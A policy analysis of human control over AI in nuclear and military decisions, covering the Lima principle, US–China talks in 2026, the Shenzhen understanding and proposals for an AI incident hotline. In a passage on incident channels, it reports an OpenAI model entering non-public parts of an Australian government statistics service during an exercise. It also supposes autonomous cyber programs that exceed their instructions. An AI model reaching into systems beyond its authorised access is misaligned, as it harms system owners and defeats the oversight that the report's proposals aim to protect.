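**Limits on autonomy in nuclear forces.** The Lima sentence is a modest example of such limits. Su and Chernavskikh (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, want governments to go beyond the phrase "human in the loop" by specifying the degree of human control and setting red lines for how much AI and what types of AI nuclear systems may contain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility of agreements on human involvement in early warning, in which even the United States and China might share an interest. Such an agreement might require an officer to confirm an attack with a second type of sensor before software could pass the alarm on.

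Outsiders could not verify this without access to some of the most secret computers in either country. A ban on nuclear-armed drones would be a little easier to monitor, because satellites can detect some vehicles and their bases, though not always what a vehicle carries. Washington may resist limits on the decision-support software it plans for its command system, and Beijing has fewer warheads and more reason to hide how it would protect and use them. Unilateral promises remain easier to make. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. This wording appears stricter than the 2022 version because it drops the undefined term "critical".

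Chinese experts have shown interest in confidence-building measures, with reservations. *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, records support for a phased approach. A commentary that CISS published on American proposals argues that any measures between China and the United States require efforts to move beyond the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other. This is a demanding condition, given that Washington and Moscow devised many of their own measures during the Cold War, when that dilemma was at its worst.

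### Commentary in IISS publications

Two contributors to the IISS's *Survival* wrote in 2026 about the human judgment these rules are meant to protect. In the April–May issue, Nathan Orlando examined its crucial role in preventing the use of nuclear weapons. His title, "Salvific User Error", suggests that a person may prevent disaster by departing from what a system expects. If so, a human in the loop is valuable only when free to disagree with the machine. In an article on regulating military AI after the war in Gaza, Anwar Mhajne argued that AI makes human biases look neutral and could push moral judgment aside. Her concern applies to any rule that requires only a person's approval, whether or not the person has thought about the decision.

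*How Ukraine Has Applied AI For Targeting, Threat Assessing And Sentiment Analysis* (Low, 2024) reproduces an analysis by Callum Fraser of the IISS, who found that AI in war is used mainly for decision support, intelligence analysis and targeting. Fraser described practice in Ukraine and did not assess the Declaration or the summits, but the Declaration's measures on testing and training would apply to all three uses.

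According to TRT World, the institute's regional security assessment of May 2026 warned of a new nuclear arms race "with the Asia-Pacific at its core", driven by larger arsenals and the spread of long-range conventional missiles. The voluntary rules on AI do not limit the size of arsenals or the spread of these missiles.

### Voluntary rules and the states outside them

The main objection to all these texts is that the states with the most advanced military AI either stay away or sign promises that don't require them to give anything up. RSIS's *Military AI Governance in 2024* argues that enforceable constraints are hard to impose without binding agreements. Depp, who supports the Declaration, also argues that talking only to governments that already agree just records an existing norm. Events since then support the critics. REAIM had the support of both the United States and China in 2023,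 one of them in 2024 and neither in 2026. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Michael Horowitz, an American specialist on military AI, warning of a growing gap between diplomats who discuss restraint and armed forces that are rushing to adopt the technology.

It is not clear that a treaty would do better, since the same powers could decline to join it and it would face the same problems of verification. Yang's *'Machine warfare is coming'* reports that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said in a lecture at Tsinghua that a global convention was unlikely in the short term and called for pragmatic dialogue instead. Voluntary texts can also affect the states that sign them. Depp expects common standards to help allies operate together, since one army may refuse to fight beside systems it considers unsafe. The nuclear clause reappeared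 in Seoul after its removal from the Declaration, and Pakistan accepted a promise there that it had not made before.

Whether a nuclear power limits AI's role in nuclear decisions may depend more on how secure it feels than on any of these texts. Horowitz (2026) argues that states more confident in their ability to strike back after an attack are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation, though he cautions that the evidence is still early. If he is right, China's nuclear build-up could make Beijing less tempted to automate, even as it adds to the arms race that the IISS described.

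## The Trump–Xi talks, 2025–2026

Donald Trump took office two months after the Lima meeting. The Lima promise on nuclear weapons had no legal force, so his administration could have let it lapse without formal action. Both governments have kept to the idea separately, China in its November 2025 white paper and the Trump administration in its own May 2026 promise. But the Chinese accounts of the September and November 2026 summits do not repeat the joint sentence from Lima.

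Experts still treat the Lima principle as a starting point. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, cites Lora Saalman of SIPRI, who wrote in February 2026 that the principle was an important point of convergence. She added that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, which the principle allows.

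### The Beijing summit

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear strategy, stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first in a crisis. The presidents applied the term to the whole relationship, including trade. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the two governments' accounts and found a "mutually useful ambiguity". The White House emphasised deals, Beijing emphasised a doctrine, and the two governments meant different things by stability.

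The presidents also discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, so about 20 months of Trump's term passed without one.

The talks began as part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesman as saying that the first session took place during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, in the United States. This helps to explain why Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has given much of the American side's public account of the talks. In China, AI is a formal responsibility of the foreign ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles.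 Washington has no single office of that kind, according to Reuters.

### The strategic stability panel in Singapore

Two weeks after the Beijing summit, the IISS held a session called "Managing Threats to Strategic Stability" at its Shangri-La Dialogue. The speakers discussed AI at length, although it was not the official subject. Mothership (2026), a Singapore news site, reported the same of nearly all the other sessions. The exception was the address by Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon.

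Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands the Pakistan Army's 1 Corps and its rocket force, argued that AI leaves people too little time to think. He based this on the OODA loop, a military model in which a commander observes, orients himself, decides and acts. The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* quotes him as saying that AI compresses the loop until "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough". He said people would then act irrationally and in extreme ways.

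General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, also saw a "huge risk in escalation", but he expected armed forces to use AI anyway because they were already doing so. The Pentagon had confirmed using it to sift data and speed up targeting decisions in its war with Iran, a campaign that had struck more than 13,000 targets. Mirjana Spoljaric of the Red Cross, who had spoken at the 2024 conference, said the person pulling the trigger might now be thousands of kilometres away. She thought AI could protect civilians, but so far she saw only the negative side.

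Major General Meng Xiangqing, a professor at China's National Defense University, discussed the American and Israeli use of AI in the first days of that war. He repeated China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and his main proposal was that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states negotiate a treaty to the same effect. Jiang Chenglong (2026) reported in *Major powers urged to guard strategic stability* that the dangers Meng listed included hegemonism, nuclear conflict and the erosion of arms control. The Next Web's headline about AI eclipsing nuclear weapons therefore fits Zakria's remarks better than Meng's.

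Zakria's argument is convincing for conventional combat but applies only indirectly to nuclear decisions. Software does not change how long a missile takes to arrive, and better sensors might give a leader slightly more warning. AI could still shorten the time leaders have to decide if a fast conventional war began to destroy missiles or command posts before they understood what was happening. Meng's treaty would partly help, because a state that trusted its rivals not to strike first would have less reason to hurry. But it would not stop a government from launching on warning, meaning after it detects an attack but before the missiles land.

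### The Washington state visit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments announced a new regular dialogue on AI and a new channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements side by side, and their wording is almost identical. Both said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the administration's new name for all AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on this term. The Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue" throughout. The timing also differed slightly, with the next exchange promised "by" November in the American text and "in"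 November in the Chinese one.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's full list of outcomes. Its only reference to nuclear weapons is a demand that Iran not develop them. Separately from the eight items, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter more for nuclear risk than the AI dialogue, because it would connect the people who control the weapons. CBS News reported that both governments had confirmed plans to speed up this work. CBS found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

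The governments also had different ideas of what the dialogue was for. Asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he described the talks with Washington as part of the wider relationship of "strategic stability". In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further and wanted the two countries to discuss rules and standards that would apply globally, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

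Bessent described a narrower and more practical agenda in a speech released on 10 November and summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology, and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. China's list of outcomes includes the incident channel but not testing or human judgment, so the speech doesn't establish that Beijing had agreed to discuss those two subjects, only that Washington wanted to.

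It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen two days later. Either government could count that conversation as the exchange, but China's account of the meeting does not describe it as one.

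### The Shenzhen understanding

The two presidents met on 19 November 2026 during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent, who had made the trip, told CNBC that the leaders had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes him as saying they agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

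China's account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The text does not mention military decisions. It presents the remark as Xi's own view and uses the words "the two sides agreed" for a separate plan of action for the relationship. The AsiaOne report relies on Bessent's interview and quotes no written text of the agreement either.

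| Statement | What it covers | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, both governments, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Control |
| Trump administration alone, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions | In the loop "in all cases" |
| Shenzhen, in Bessent's account | "Any military decisions", or only "major" actions | Involvement |
| Shenzhen, in China's account | AI in general | Control |

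Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons but sets a weaker requirement for human control. At Lima the presidents spoke of human *control* over a decision, while Bessent spoke of humans being *involved* in decisions "that SI makes". Taken literally, his wording would allow a program to make the choice while an officer watched. He was answering questions on television, so his exact words may not reflect what the presidents discussed, but they are the best available guide to the agreement because there is no written text.

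He also gave two different limits, saying in one place that the agreement covers any military decision and in another that it covers only major operations. The first would conflict with existing weapons, such as warship guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would be too slow. The second probably exempts those guns, but somebody has to decide what counts as major. A single drone that sinks a ship by mistake could start a war, though nobody would have called its patrol a major operation beforehand. Either limit would cover a nuclear attack, so the choice between them neither weakens nor strengthens the Lima promise.

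There are reasons to believe some understanding exists. Bessent had put human judgment on the American agenda nine days before the meeting, and China had told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. Xi would have given up little by agreeing to a similar phrase in conversation. But Bessent presented the agreement as one of the main achievements of the trip, which gave him a motive to make it sound firm, and it is somewhat at odds with the American votes against UN texts on military AI the year before.

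Trump's comments were less specific. He said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two leaders still differed, as the title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

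The dispute over chips continued alongside these talks, as it had in Geneva. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of the time.

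### An incident channel when minutes matter

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had proposed more exact rules shortly before the Washington visit. Both took part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University's CISS have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their recommendations.

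Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or its most important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the intrusion. This would restrict more than the Lima sentence does, because it would apply to a conventional operation that could lead to a nuclear one.

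Jiang proposes red lines against letting AI decide independently to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and further protection for energy, finance and health care. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Bessent's account of Shenzhen, two months later, illustrates this problem. A general who approves a month-long cyber campaign and lets software choose each target has been "involved", but may not know that one of the targets is a nuclear command network.

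Jiang describes a separate problem, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. Sisson's rule might not prevent this, because nobody would have chosen to start an attack. Jiang therefore recommends a military hotline that governments could use to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

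EconoTimes reports that one such accident occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The system held health statistics and belonged to an American ally. If a model had instead entered a Chinese military network during a crisis, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect the American government.

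To help in such a case, a warning must be sent and passed on quickly. The country responsible must first notice what its software is doing. A duty officer must then be able to send a notice without asking a minister, preferably in a format both sides have already agreed. The notice should identify the system, the time the incident began and the steps the sender is taking to stop it. "Under investigation" may be the most useful of Jiang's three categories, because the sender will rarely know the cause in the first minutes. The receiving country must have someone on duty at all hours to authenticate the notice and pass it to the officers assessing the attack.

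Suppose, with invented figures, that the attacked government will decide on its reply in 15 minutes. If the sender takes six minutes to detect the fault and the receiver needs three to check the sender's message and pass it on, the sender has six minutes to write and approve that message, which is enough for a duty officer with a prepared form but not for a committee.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China's system could work at this speed. In an article that Reuters quotes, she argues that Chinese officials do not want to communicate with Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Her evidence includes the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023, when Chinese officials refused to answer American calls. The case suggests that a new telephone line would achieve little unless Beijing also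 allowed junior officers to use it. It does not show that a channel for AI would fail, since China might be quicker to explain its own accident than to take an angry call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two capitals need a habit of talking before a crisis begins.

The other side might not believe even a prompt message, because a government planning a real attack could report an accident to delay the response. The sender would have to support its claim with evidence the other side could check, for example by halting the intrusion or handing over technical details that helped the defenders find and remove the program. Those details might also reveal how a secret weapon works. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. This is realistic for routine contacts but might not persuade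 a government that thinks it is under attack.

The two governments have settled little of this in public. EconoTimes found no statement of who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other. If the threshold is too low, officers will start to ignore the alerts, and if it is too high, the channel may go unused when it is needed. Bessent has spoken of incidents involving either nation's models, which could mean commercial products rather than military systems. The planned military memorandum may be a better place for the hotline Jiang has in mind.

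### AI and the survival of China's missiles

An incident channel is meant for accidents, but some of the most dangerous uses of AI would be deliberate. If American software could find China's nuclear missiles, Beijing might fear losing them in a first strike, even if a person controlled every launch decision on both sides. Neither side would have an incident to report, because the software would be working as intended.

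Senior Chinese officials have paid close attention to American targeting. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. The remarks that Reuters quotes do not mention China's own missiles, but Chinese officers would have reason to ask whether tools that search data for targets in Iran could also search for missile launchers in China.

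A mobile launcher survives by moving and hiding. Satellites may photograph it, but analysts cannot examine every image before it moves again. Software could search the images faster, combine them with radar and intercepted signals, and predict where the launcher will go next. An attacker would still need to find nearly all the launchers at about the same time, because a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities.

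The chance of destroying all of China's launchers in a first strike depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose China has 100 launchers and an American strike has the same independent chance *p* of finding and destroying each one. On average 100(1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance of destroying them all is *p*¹⁰⁰. If *p* is 90 per cent, about ten survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is roughly one in 38,000. If *p* rises to 99 per cent, only one survives on average, and the chance of destroying them all is about 37 per cent. These figures are invented, and they overstate the attacker's chances because decoys, tunnels and bad weather would make some launchers much harder to find than others. The United States would also have to find China's submarines.

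Beijing cannot know the value of *p*, and Washington has no reason to disclose it. China could protect itself by building more missiles, dispersing them early in a crisis, delegating authority to local commanders or preparing to launch on warning. People would make each of these choices, so none would break the Lima promise or the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent described it. But the last two would make an accidental nuclear war more likely by leaving less time, or fewer people, to catch a mistake.
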